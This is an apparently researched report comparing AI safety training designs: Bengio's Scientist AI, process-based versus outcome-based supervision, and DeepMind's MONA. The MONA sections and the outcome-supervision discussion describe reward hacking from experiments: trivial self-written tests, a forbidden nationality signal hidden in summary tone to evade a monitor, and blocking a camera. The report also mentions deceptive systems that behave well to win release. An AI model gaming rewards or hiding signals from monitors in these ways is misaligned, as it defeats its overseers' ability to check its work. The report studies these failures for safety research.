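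The 2026 paper makes a more modest argument, that the new format loses no information. For any piece of text, one could query the predictor for the probability of each possible next token and recover the predictions of a standard language model. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a requirement for any implementation and have not tested it. Even if it holds, it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would learn as much from the same compute.

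Bengio's dollar estimates are very rough. He thought hundreds of millions would be enough for a demonstration and that a full-scale model trained from scratch would take billions, but he did not present a budget for either. The first figure is the amount he hoped to raise. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, and he expected negotiations with governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon. Canada and Germany have backed the project with public money in 2026. His estimates also include the cost of finding out whether the design works, which a company that copied a successful demonstration would not have to pay again.

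### What the explanations cost to compute

No computer could calculate the Bayesian posterior exactly, because it would have to weigh every possible theory of the world. Bengio and colleagues respond in an appendix that their accuracy guarantees apply only in the limit, as data and compute grow. Until then, they would allow a margin for error and have the system abstain when it is too uncertain. In their 2025 paper, they argue that more compute would make a Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution and more compute brings the system closer to it. Neither claim indicates how much compute a Scientist AI would need to match a frontier model.

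The less accurate the predictor, the more actions its guardrail must block to stay safe. If a developer wants to block every action with at least a 1% probability of harm, and the predictor's estimates can be wrong by 0.4 percentage points, the guardrail must block every action estimated at 0.6% or more. If the estimates can be wrong by 0.9 points, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which may block much ordinary work. A guardrail that relies on an inaccurate predictor can therefore be safe but too cautious to sell.

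The predictor can answer directly or improve its answer by averaging over several sampled explanations. Averaging over m explanations with k statements each takes m × (k + 1) evaluations, because the predictor evaluates every statement and then the answer for each explanation. With 16 explanations of four statements, that is 80 evaluations, compared with one for a direct answer. The researchers don't give sample numbers, so the table assumes four statements per explanation and a standard deviation of 0.2 among the answers suggested by different explanations. The last column shows how often sampling would miss a possibility to which the predictor assigns a 1% probability.

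| Explanations averaged | Evaluations | Standard error of the answer | Chance of missing a 1% possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 16 | 80 | 0.05 | 85% |
| 100 | 500 | 0.02 | 37% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 2% |

Halving the error takes four times as many explanations. The last column matters most for a guardrail, because a request may be dangerous only under an unlikely interpretation, for example that the person asking about a chemical is planning an attack. A good explainer could reduce the number of explanations needed by proposing the worrying interpretation every time. The system could then weigh the cases where it is true and where it is false, instead of relying on chance to sample them. How well an explainer can learn to do this is an empirical question.

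A guarded answer also needs three predictions: the answer, the harm if it is released, and the harm if it is not. With 16 explanations for each prediction, this comes to 240 evaluations. That is far more computation than a model uses to reply immediately, but many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer a hard question. If each evaluation processed 50 new tokens, 240 of them would process 12,000, so the difference for such questions might be small. The overhead would matter much more for a guardrail that has to check every step of a fast agent.

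The explainer also runs during training, which casts some doubt on the claim that training would cost about the same. Suppose the system samples one explanation of four statements for each statement it learns from. It would then make five evaluations where ordinary pretraining makes one, not counting the compute used to write the explanations. If nothing offset this, the fivefold increase in compute would cause a delay of one year at the current growth in compute, or about seven months if algorithms also improve at 3 times a year. Engineers could probably share much of the computation between evaluations, and better reasoning might let the model learn more from each example. But Bengio's reasons for expecting similar costs concern the parts of the process that stay the same, and the explainer is new.

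### Learning to act without rewards for results

For a company that wants to replace its agents with a Scientist AI, getting it to act competently is a harder problem than the cost of compute. Wiblin recalled that a year or two earlier, models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become useful. He asked whether a Scientist AI would be similarly inept. Bengio answered that it could learn from records of what agents did and what happened next, and use them to estimate the probability that an action achieves a goal. The scaffold could then choose actions likely to achieve the user's goal and unlikely to cause harm.

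The records could come from any agent, or from people, so the predictor could use a lot of experience without any trial and error of its own, but it would depend on others. The best records of long computer tasks will probably come from the RL-trained agents that Bengio considers dangerous, and the companies that own those agents may not share the records. The records also don't show what would have happened if an agent had tried something entirely new. AlphaGo could play an untried move and see what followed, whereas a predictor would have to work out the move's value from what it already knew.

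In response to the worry that a passive system can't compete, Bengio and colleagues place the activity outside the predictor. The scaffold or a person can search a database, run a program or carry out an experiment, then give the predictor the result as context. The predictor can also help choose the experiment. If two theories are equally likely, a test for which they predict different results provides one bit of information and settles the question, while a test for which they predict the same result provides none. A Scientist AI could therefore gather evidence, which answers much of Gwern's argument that systems need to act to learn.

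The predictor can't improve continuously through rewards for its own results. The researchers acknowledge that training it on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they are trying to remove. It can learn from deployment only in another round of training, where the lessons count only as evidence about the world. Bengio thinks this is a small loss, because pretraining works better than RL and his method resembles pretraining. But pretraining alone did not produce the agents that companies now sell. The 2026 paper doesn't describe an agentic version, and Bengio told Wiblin that one might take "more years than months".

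### The cheaper version has no guarantee

LawZero can't afford to train a frontier model from scratch. It can continue training an existing model with the new objective and the tagged data, a much cheaper process called fine-tuning. Bengio thinks the result would probably be safe enough to be useful but accepts that it would lose the mathematical guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues specify that a true Scientist AI does not start from a pretrained language model, because the safety argument depends on dangerous predictors being rare when training begins. An untrained network could carry out a complicated deception only by an extremely unlikely accident, so dangerous predictors are very rare at that point, and the theorem limits how much training can increase their share. A pretrained language model has already learned how people deceive one another and may have picked up some human drives, so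 nobody can assume that dangerous predictors are rare among models that start from one.

A company could soon test a fine-tuned guardrail for a small fraction of the price of a new model, but the guardrail would lack the strong guarantee, and the evidence for its honesty would come from experiments, as it does for existing safety methods. The version with the guarantee needs a full training run, and the first developer to pay for one would do so without knowing whether the product will be competitive.

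### The missing comparison

Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 paper contains no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a head-to-head comparison since. Bengio described two comparisons that LawZero plans to run. In one, it would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each, on both honesty and capability, with an ordinary public model of the same size trained on the same data. The models would be too small to compete commercially, and as with the LSTM, a small comparison might not show how the loss in competitiveness changes with scale.

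In the other, the researchers would fine-tune a larger model and measure its deception and capability repeatedly during training. Bengio hopes that deception will decline steadily while capability stays the same. His team has already had trouble measuring capability, because most of the public models it tried lose points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers trained them too closely on the tests, so any further training lowers scores that never reflected real ability.

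This could make a Scientist AI look less competitive than it is. Suppose a model scores 70 on a benchmark, and 61 after fine-tuning with the new objective. If a copy fine-tuned for just as long with the ordinary objective scores 63, the safe design accounts for only two of the nine points lost. Including this control and using new test questions that no developer has seen would make the result much easier to trust. Bengio said he was confident of finding a way around the problem, but did not describe one.

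### Why companies have not adopted it

Wiblin doubted that a Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, AI companies would presumably be investing in it already. Bengio thought the companies didn't understand the idea, since he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said they were so afraid of falling behind that they gave all their attention to small improvements in the current approach. He thought they had the money to try something else but lacked the people and the focus.

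The July paper has weakened the first explanation, though companies have had only a few months to react to a theoretical proposal. The second is plausible. Wiblin observed that if a leading company moved 20% of its staff to a new method and the method failed, it would fall behind its main rival. He thought a company that was already losing might find the bet more attractive, and Bengio agreed that this was plausible. The companies' reluctance is therefore weak evidence about whether the design works, but it shows that the claim of equal or better performance has not convinced the people who would profit from it.

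Safety researchers have reasons to work on something other than Scientist AI. Wiblin described a common view among them that current practices carry perhaps a 50% risk of disaster, and that fixing the worst mistakes could cut this to 10%. Removing the remaining 10 points would be worth only a quarter as much as removing the first 40, so the easier fixes should come first, especially if Scientist AI might arrive too late. Bengio doesn't reject these fixes, but he considers even a 1% risk of everyone dying unacceptable and thinks it unwise to rely on one approach.

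Delay would not necessarily make a Scientist AI weaker, since developers could train it with the chips and networks available at the time. Delay would matter if companies had already handed much of their AI research to agents that might be deceptive, which Bengio considers the most dangerous step they could take. He expected the engineering to need a year or two of faster work, so he prioritizes the guardrail, which a company could add to its existing monitors without changing how it trains its agents.

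He expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and the military, where serious mistakes are expensive and businesses hesitate to use current agents. A somewhat less capable system might sell there because it is more reliable. Elsewhere, the mistakes a guardrail prevents would have to cost at least as much as its compute and the useful actions it blocks.

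## Supervising the reasoning steps instead of the result

Process-based supervision is a smaller change than Scientist AI, which would do without most of the RL that companies now use. A developer can keep the ordinary pretrained model and even RL, but rewards each step of the work for being sound and judges the steps without relying on the final result. Outcome-based supervision, the usual method, rewards only the result, so a model that solves an equation is rewarded for the right number whatever steps it took.

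### The argument for rewarding steps

The best-known case for supervising process is *The spectrum* (2022) by Ought, a research organisation that was building the AI research assistant Elicit on this principle. The paper starts from the observation that people often trust work before they have seen any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had no earlier copies to learn from.

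Nobody can specify a long-term objective such as avoiding every side effect that people would regret if they understood it, so developers reward a proxy, usually a measure of whether things seem good. Ought worries that a much stronger system will raise its score in whatever way is easiest, including by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on its trades, hires and product launches. A process-based adviser learns from a human supervisor who uses AI tools to judge in advance whether its decisions are good. If hiding a loss would improve the reported returns, the outcome-based adviser is rewarded for hiding it, while the process-based adviser is rewarded only if the supervisor approves the plan to hide it.

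Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, argue that an assistant trained on user satisfaction might steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't encourage this. MONA, a method of training on short horizons, applies the same idea. Uesato and colleagues accept that a process-trained assistant could still influence people by accident. They also warn that the steps a model writes down may not be the ones its network uses, which matters most if the model might be deceptive.

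Ought expected process supervision to make systems less competitive wherever success is easy to measure, because a developer can almost always improve a system on any one metric by training all its parts together for that metric. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems whose parts people understood, and systems trained end to end replaced them. But Ought expected process supervision to have an advantage on work such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over decades, where nobody can collect enough results to train on. It did not estimate the size of either effect.

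### How a step-level reward model works

People can't grade every step that a model writes during training, so researchers usually train a second model to do it. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this. A language model called the generator writes solutions to mathematics problems, one step to a line. Human labellers mark each step as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first mistake. The researchers then train another language model, the process reward model, to predict the label of each step.

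A whole solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. If the reward model gives the five steps of one solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.36, mostly because of the doubtful fourth step. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.97 for every step scores higher, at 0.74, although it is longer. An outcome reward model is a similar network trained only on whether complete solutions end in the right answer.

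A developer can use either kind of reward model in two ways. The simpler is to sample many solutions from the generator and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. The other is to use the scores as rewards in RL, so that the generator learns to write solutions that score well. The reward model's mistakes matter far more in RL, because the generator can learn to exploit them.

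### The 2022 comparison on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. In the most outcome-based version, the researchers gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and retrained it on the ones that reached the right answer. In the most process-based version, they trained it to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions.

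The researchers recorded how often each system's final answer was wrong. When the final answer was right, they also had people check whether any step was faulty. Each system wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, then either chose the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

| Training | How it chose an answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
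| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Outcome supervision was nearly as good on final answers and needed far less labeling, one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds. The difference is larger for a customer who also needs sound reasoning. The model gave a correct answer with sound reasoning on about 61% of problems in the first row (0.765 × 0.802) and about 69% in the second. The reasoning figures are noisy because human raters often disagreed. The first row's 19.8% reasoning error rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

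Process training also helped more when the models could decline to answer. When each skipped the 30% of questions it was least sure of, wrong answers fell about fivefold for the model trained on written steps, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. A tutoring company might value this larger drop in errors more than a slightly better score.

The outcome reward model was trained only on whether solutions reached the correct answer, but its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time, which complicates the comparison. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

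### OpenAI's larger experiment and its baseline

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, on the much harder competition problems of the MATH benchmark. For each of 500 held-out problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions. The solution that the process reward model scored highest was right 78.2% of the time. The process reward model beat the outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

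But the two reward models had learned from different data. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger and consisted of random solutions. The process model trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier version of it had scored highly, because it learned most from its mistakes on those. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner test with generators and reward models pretrained on about 200 times less computing. The large process model labelled the solutions instead of humans, so the small reward models could learn from identical solutions and differ only in the kind of label.

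Reward models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data, but the size of the advantage depends on how the outcome labels are made. One method checks only the final answer, which also rewards solutions that reach it through bad reasoning. The other counts a solution as correct only if the large process model accepts every step. Outcome labels made the second way produced noticeably better reward models, which narrowed the lead of step labels. Lightman and colleagues consider the second method the more relevant baseline, because lucky right answers may be unusually common in MATH, but they invite readers to draw their own conclusions. For a developer deciding whether to pay for step labels, checking the final answer is the more realistic alternative, because the second method needs a model already trained on 800,000 of them.

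Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "incurs a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But their experiment showed only that step labels produce a better judge of solutions, because they chose not to use RL to train the model that writes the solutions. They also left out the price of the labels. The strongest alternative to process supervision has changed since then, because developers learned to train that model with RL on final answers.

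### What the labels cost

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, and kept about 800,000 labels after removing quality checks and unfinished work. They don't give a price per label, so the table uses three assumed prices. Ten cents pays for 12 seconds of a labeller's time at $30 an hour, 50 cents pays for a minute at the same rate, and $15 pays for nine minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour. The last column shows the cost without the strategy of labelling convincing wrong solutions. That strategy made the data about 2.6 times as efficient in the small-scale tests.

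| Assumed price per label | Uesato's 9,856 labels | Lightman's 1,085,590 labels | Lightman's, without the selection strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1,000 | $109,000 | $282,000 |
| $0.50 | $4,900 | $543,000 | $1.4 million |
| $15 | $148,000 | $16.3 million | $42.3 million |

At 50 cents per label, the whole dataset costs about 0.1% of the $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. At a minute per label, the work takes about 18,000 hours, or four and a half weeks for 100 full-time labellers. A fixed set of step labels for school and competition mathematics is therefore cheap for a large company. The cost rises quickly where only specialists can judge a step, and much further if people have to label the model's new output throughout RL.

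The OpenAI labels were also less independent of results than the definition of process-based supervision implies. The labellers saw the correct final answer, though not a worked solution, because it helped them resolve misunderstandings. The researchers also used final answers to decide which solutions to send for labelling. A company labelling steps in work without known answers would have neither aid, and would probably get less accurate labels for its money.

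### Why DeepSeek rewarded only results

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most detailed account of why a leading developer chose to supervise results instead of reasoning steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RL alone. A program checked whether its mathematical answers matched the known ones and whether its code passed tests. R1-Zero also earned an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. During training, its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

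DeepSeek also tried process reward models and listed three problems. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so the developer has to keep retraining it, which takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found that these models rank finished solutions well, but thought their benefits too small to justify the extra computing power in large-scale RL. It gave no scores for the trial and said the failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

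This is compatible with the OpenAI result. Lightman and colleagues' reward model only had to pick among solutions from a generator that was not trained to maximize its score, and it still made mistakes. In one problem, two people exchange balls between bags, and the model accepted a solution that counted only half of the ways the bags could end up matching. If a generator trained with RL against that model made such an error, it would be rewarded and learn to repeat it. *DeepSeek-R1* raises the same objection to learned outcome reward models, whereas a program that compares two numbers is very hard to fool. The choice was therefore as much between a program and a neural network as between results and steps.

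Human labels would avoid the weaknesses of a learned judge, but they would be expensive. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 512 responses, or about 5.3 million responses. If an average response had 100 steps, labelling every step would take about 532 million labels. At 50 cents each, that is $266 million, more than half of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024. Labelling only a sample would be cheaper, but a learned model would have to judge the rest.

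DeepSeek also thought that human ideas about good reasoning might hold the model back. R1-Zero learned to write much longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, without anyone showing it how. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make the reasoning easier to follow in the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and found that the reward slightly reduced performance.

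R1-Zero scored 95.9% with a single attempt per problem on the same 500 held-out MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues used, compared with their 78.2% for the best of 1,860 attempts. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of supervision, because DeepSeek started from a newer base model, and its ordinary chat model already scored 90.2%. But the baseline had risen considerably in less than two years, and a process-based method now has to compete with outcome-based RL.

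### Whether outcomes are harder to learn from

Step labels show where a solution went wrong, while a wrong final answer to a 50-step problem shows only that at least one step was bad. Under certain conditions, this advantage is limited. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes then needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

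The method starts with complete solutions and a total score for each. It fits a function that gives every step a reward, so that the rewards for a solution add up as closely as possible to its total score. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can use these inferred ones. The resulting error in estimating how well a new version of the model performs is at most on the order of H^1.5 × √(C × log(R/δ) / n), where H is the number of steps, n the number of scored solutions, R the number of reward functions considered, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures how far the new version's behaviour departs from the behaviour in the data.

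To keep the same guarantee with ten times as many steps, a developer might need 1,000 times as many solutions, because n has to grow with H³. This is an upper limit, and long tasks also make learning from step rewards harder, so the factor of 1,000 isn't the gap between the two methods. With both kinds of supervision, C can also be very large for a language model, since each new step depends on all the text before it and a changed model soon writes text that the old one almost never produced. The theorem suggests that outcome training has no unavoidable disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a developer can collect enough data for either method.

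It also does not address the safety argument. Jia and colleagues assume that a solution's total score is the sum of the true values of its steps. Under this assumption, a worthless step adds nothing to the score, but Ought is concerned about harmful steps that raise it.

### Cheap step labels that come from results

Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer can turn outcomes into ideal step rewards by using the advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much higher the expected final score is after a step than after the model's average choice at that point. A program can estimate it by letting the model finish the same solution many times from just before the step and from just after it. If 40% of the attempts succeed from before the step and 70% from after it, the step earns a reward of 0.3.

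This method removes the need for human labellers and for a definition of a good step, but it takes a lot of computing. Making twenty attempts from each point in a 100-step solution adds 2,000 attempts. Several research groups have trained process reward models on automatic labels of this general kind, and Jia and colleagues suspected from the results that human step labels were less essential than they had seemed.

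Automatic labels based on outcomes reward any step that leads to a high final score, even though they look like process supervision. Suppose an AI financial adviser is scored on whether clients are satisfied after a month, and a reassuring lie raises the chance that they are from 40% to 70%. The lie gets a label of 0.3, the same as good advice with the same effect. A person who judged the step itself would reject it. Automatic labels may close the performance gap, but a developer who uses them shouldn't claim the safety benefit that Ought described.

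A program can also reward each step for matching a worked solution that a person wrote. This keeps a human standard for the reasoning, but someone has to write the solutions, and a valid alternative route may receive no reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used this method on GSM8K with a very small model of half a billion parameters. With step rewards alone, the model solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% with final-answer rewards alone. Mixtures of the two fell in between, except that 10% step reward and 90% final-answer reward reached only 49.3%.

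The reasoning behind these scores was less impressive. Palandye and colleagues write in their summary that step rewards produced more valid reasoning, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. On 45 questions they examined closely, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model and 60% for a model trained on a mixture of the two with 90% step reward. The step-rewarded model had learned to write long chains with many correct calculations and some contradictions, despite a penalty for excessive length. This is a small-scale example of the kind of reward hacking that DeepSeek feared.

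Using a model this small may also favour step rewards. DeepSeek found that outcome-based RL did not meaningfully improve AIME results with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, and worked well only with much larger ones. If outcome training improves with scale in this way, a small experiment will make process supervision look more competitive than it would be with frontier models.

### Keeping the final answer in charge

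Recent research has mostly tried to combine outcome rewards and step rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that outcome rewards are easy to collect where a program can check the answer but don't show which step mattered, while step rewards are more informative but harder to collect, and easier to hack if designers specify them badly. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to address this trade-off by adding learned step scores to RL without losing the reliability of checked answers.

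If every well-written step receives a bonus, a fluent but wrong solution can receive a large reward. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by subtracting the average bonus of the wrong solutions to a problem from each of them. For example, three wrong solutions with step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model still learns which wrong attempt was most promising, but wrong solutions get no bonus on average, and the final answer remains the dominant signal.

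*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) extends the evidence beyond pure mathematics, to agents that analyse data and answer questions about it. An agent whose training included step rewards scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, ahead of one trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent soon settled into a narrow range of behaviour and stopped improving after about 200 rounds, while the other kept exploring. However, the questions still had checkable answers.

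These results suggest that the performance gap has narrowed, mainly because developers can now add step rewards to result rewards. They don't show that a large model trained on steps alone can match one trained on results. Adding step rewards also has limited value for safety, because a combined reward based mostly on the final answer still rewards the model for reaching a good result through bad steps.

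Developers can also use a rubric reward, where a grading model scores a response against written criteria, such as whether a medical summary mentions a drug's interactions. This supervises process only if the criteria describe how to do the work. Another option is a generative step verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it accepts or rejects a step. People can inspect that reasoning, but generating it takes more computing. Both methods still use a neural network as the judge, so DeepSeek's objection about reward hacking applies to them.

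### Work without checkable answers

Mathematics is an unusual test case because good steps and good results nearly always go together. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of supervision to differ more in fields where manipulation or some other undesirable step can improve the result. In those fields, outcome training may produce much worse behaviour than the mathematics experiments suggest. It may also produce higher scores, so a developer who gives it up would seem to lose more. Some of that loss would be illusory, as when an assistant earns high ratings by flattering its users, but some would be real. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. An AI can improve a chip's layout using measurements of power consumption and area, while supervising each decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

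A similar loss can occur wherever skill depends on recognising patterns that nobody can put into words. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to defend its guess at the next word in a document. The most likely word may be hard to justify, so a model that needs to convince a judge may choose one that is easier to defend. The paper raises this as a problem for training models through debate, but a supervisor who rewards only clearly justified steps would create the same incentive. It also cites an experiment by Kirchner and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. The solutions became easier to follow, but accuracy fell modestly.

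Recchia and colleagues call it an open question how well step supervision learned in mathematics carries over to medicine, law, language and biology, where reasoning is less orderly and errors are more ambiguous. They built sets of long solutions in five fields, with errors marked or checked by experts, partly so that researchers could test this transfer. They note that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are slow and expensive to produce, which makes the $15 row of the cost table more realistic for such work than the 50-cent row.

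Outcome supervision also becomes weaker when no program can check the answer. R1-Zero, trained only on checkable tasks, scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. To make R1 useful for general requests, DeepSeek had to add examples to imitate and a learned model of which answers people prefer. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training rounds because longer use could lead to reward hacking. On such tasks, both methods depend on a judge that the model can learn to fool, so process supervision loses its main competitive disadvantage.

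Outcome training is hardly an option for tasks whose results arrive after decades, so the relevant comparison is between process supervision and training an AI to imitate or please people. Process supervision could well be the stronger method there, as Ought hoped, but experiments have not yet tested it on such tasks. Ought expected companies to switch to process-based methods for their most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble and the methods were good enough by then. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check millions of answers for almost nothing, companies have little commercial reason to give up outcome rewards.

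## Training on short horizons with an overseer's approval

Rewarding each step of the work doesn't stop a model from learning to cheat across several steps. Ordinary RL also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes a later one easier to fake. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which removes this link by rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer. The agent can't learn from distant results that the overseer did not foresee, and the method's loss of competitiveness is the value of those lessons.

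### How the two objectives differ

Let r(i) be the reward for an agent's i-th action and T the number of its last action. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less.

| Training method | What the i-th action should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | the expected value of r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) |
| MONA | r(i) + approval(i) |

The approval reward, approval(i), is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. Under MONA, the agent's foresight comes from the overseer rather than from the training algorithm, which in ordinary RL can discover plans that nobody understands.

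Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for passing those tests. A grader gives thorough tests 0.09 and trivial tests 0.08, but the program then earns 0.60 with thorough tests and 1.00 with trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary RL trains the agent on the total reward, which is 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.08 for trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the grader's score alone, so the agent learns to write thorough tests. This works even if the grader doesn't recognise the scheme, as long as it scores trivial tests slightly lower.

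MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. When the agent writes the program, it can list the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem and earn just as high a reward for that step. It can also mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. They argue that single-step cheating is easier to catch, because one step gives an agent fewer ways to mislead people and less chance to reach situations they don't understand. They also warn that the method offers no guarantee, since an agent could learn long-term scheming from something other than its RL rewards.

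### Earlier versions of the idea

MONA's use of overseer approval goes back to Paul Christiano's work in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent that estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano proposed this as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own.

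*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) links short-horizon training to research by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive systems, which develop their own goals during training and behave well only so that developers will release them. A system that cares only about its next reward gains nothing by behaving well to secure a later release, so short-horizon training is a partial defence against this deception. Hubinger later graded an approval-based design for safety and competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

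Companies already train chatbots in much this way. Raters score single responses, and the training doesn't pass rewards back to earlier responses. David Lindner, who helped create MONA, made this point in a podcast interview (Filan 2025). MONA would therefore do little to make chatbots less competitive than they are now. It is still unclear how much less competitive it would make agents that companies would otherwise train on the results of long tasks.

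### Lower measured reward, better code

Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 1,149 short Python problems, 500 of which they kept for evaluation. They gave both methods the same rewards and ran each ten times with different random seeds. A fixed copy of the model graded the agent's tests for correctness but not coverage. The program then earned a score for the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

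After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent sorted the list. By the end, the ordinary agent had the higher observed reward, but the MONA agent did better on good tests that the researchers had held back. A developer who saw only the training scores would have concluded that MONA made the agent worse.

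The researchers made cheating unusually attractive, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, so returning a list unsorted saved eight characters and increased the reward by 0.016. The researchers also had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer", because Google had already trained it so thoroughly on similar problems that RL could not improve it. Without that instruction, the model still learned to cheat under ordinary RL and learned nothing new under MONA.

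Filan asked why MONA's agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were technically correct. Lindner thought the grader, although told to check correctness, probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive tests. The team had not tried a grader that rewarded only correctness. Lindner considered the imperfect grader a fair model of a person who can't fully judge the work but finds ten identical tests odd.

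### Loan decisions and the forbidden signal

In the loan experiment, the same model read an invented application, wrote a summary, and then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the data so that lending when income exceeded expenses was right 70% of the time. Deciding by nationality was right 100% of the time, because every applicant who should get a loan was Welsh and every other applicant was English.

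A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 without using nationality and 1 with it. Over five seeds for each method, MONA came close to 0.4 and ordinary RL scored well above it, and neither agent triggered the monitor. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh, and as "leaving very little disposable income" when she was English.

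MONA's measured reward is up to 0.6 lower than the ordinary agent's, out of a maximum of 1, which is equivalent to 30 percentage points of accuracy. The whole gap comes from the ordinary agent's use of a signal that the designers had forbidden. A lender that may not use nationality couldn't use that agent at all, so its proper baseline is a reward of 0.4, and MONA loses almost nothing relative to that.

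The researchers could work this out only because they had built the data and knew the ceiling on accuracy. A bank with real applications would see that the MONA agent was less accurate but would not know why. The agent might be less accurate because it was not using nationality, or because the overseer had failed to appreciate a legitimate pattern in people's finances, which would be a real loss to the bank.

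The task also made it easy for MONA to produce a useful summary, even though its training did not reward the summary for helping with the decision that followed. Lindner explained that each application held only five to ten relevant facts, and that the agent could repeat them all because the summary had no length limit. He expected performance to drop if the applications were long and the summaries short.

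### Horizon and noise in the camera puzzle

The experiment on longer tasks used a puzzle on a 4-by-4 grid, in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want it to deliver one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. But the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box, minus 0.01 for each move. If it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both. Delivering the second box always increases the total reward, because it would take 100 extra moves to cancel the gain and a game lasts at most 50.

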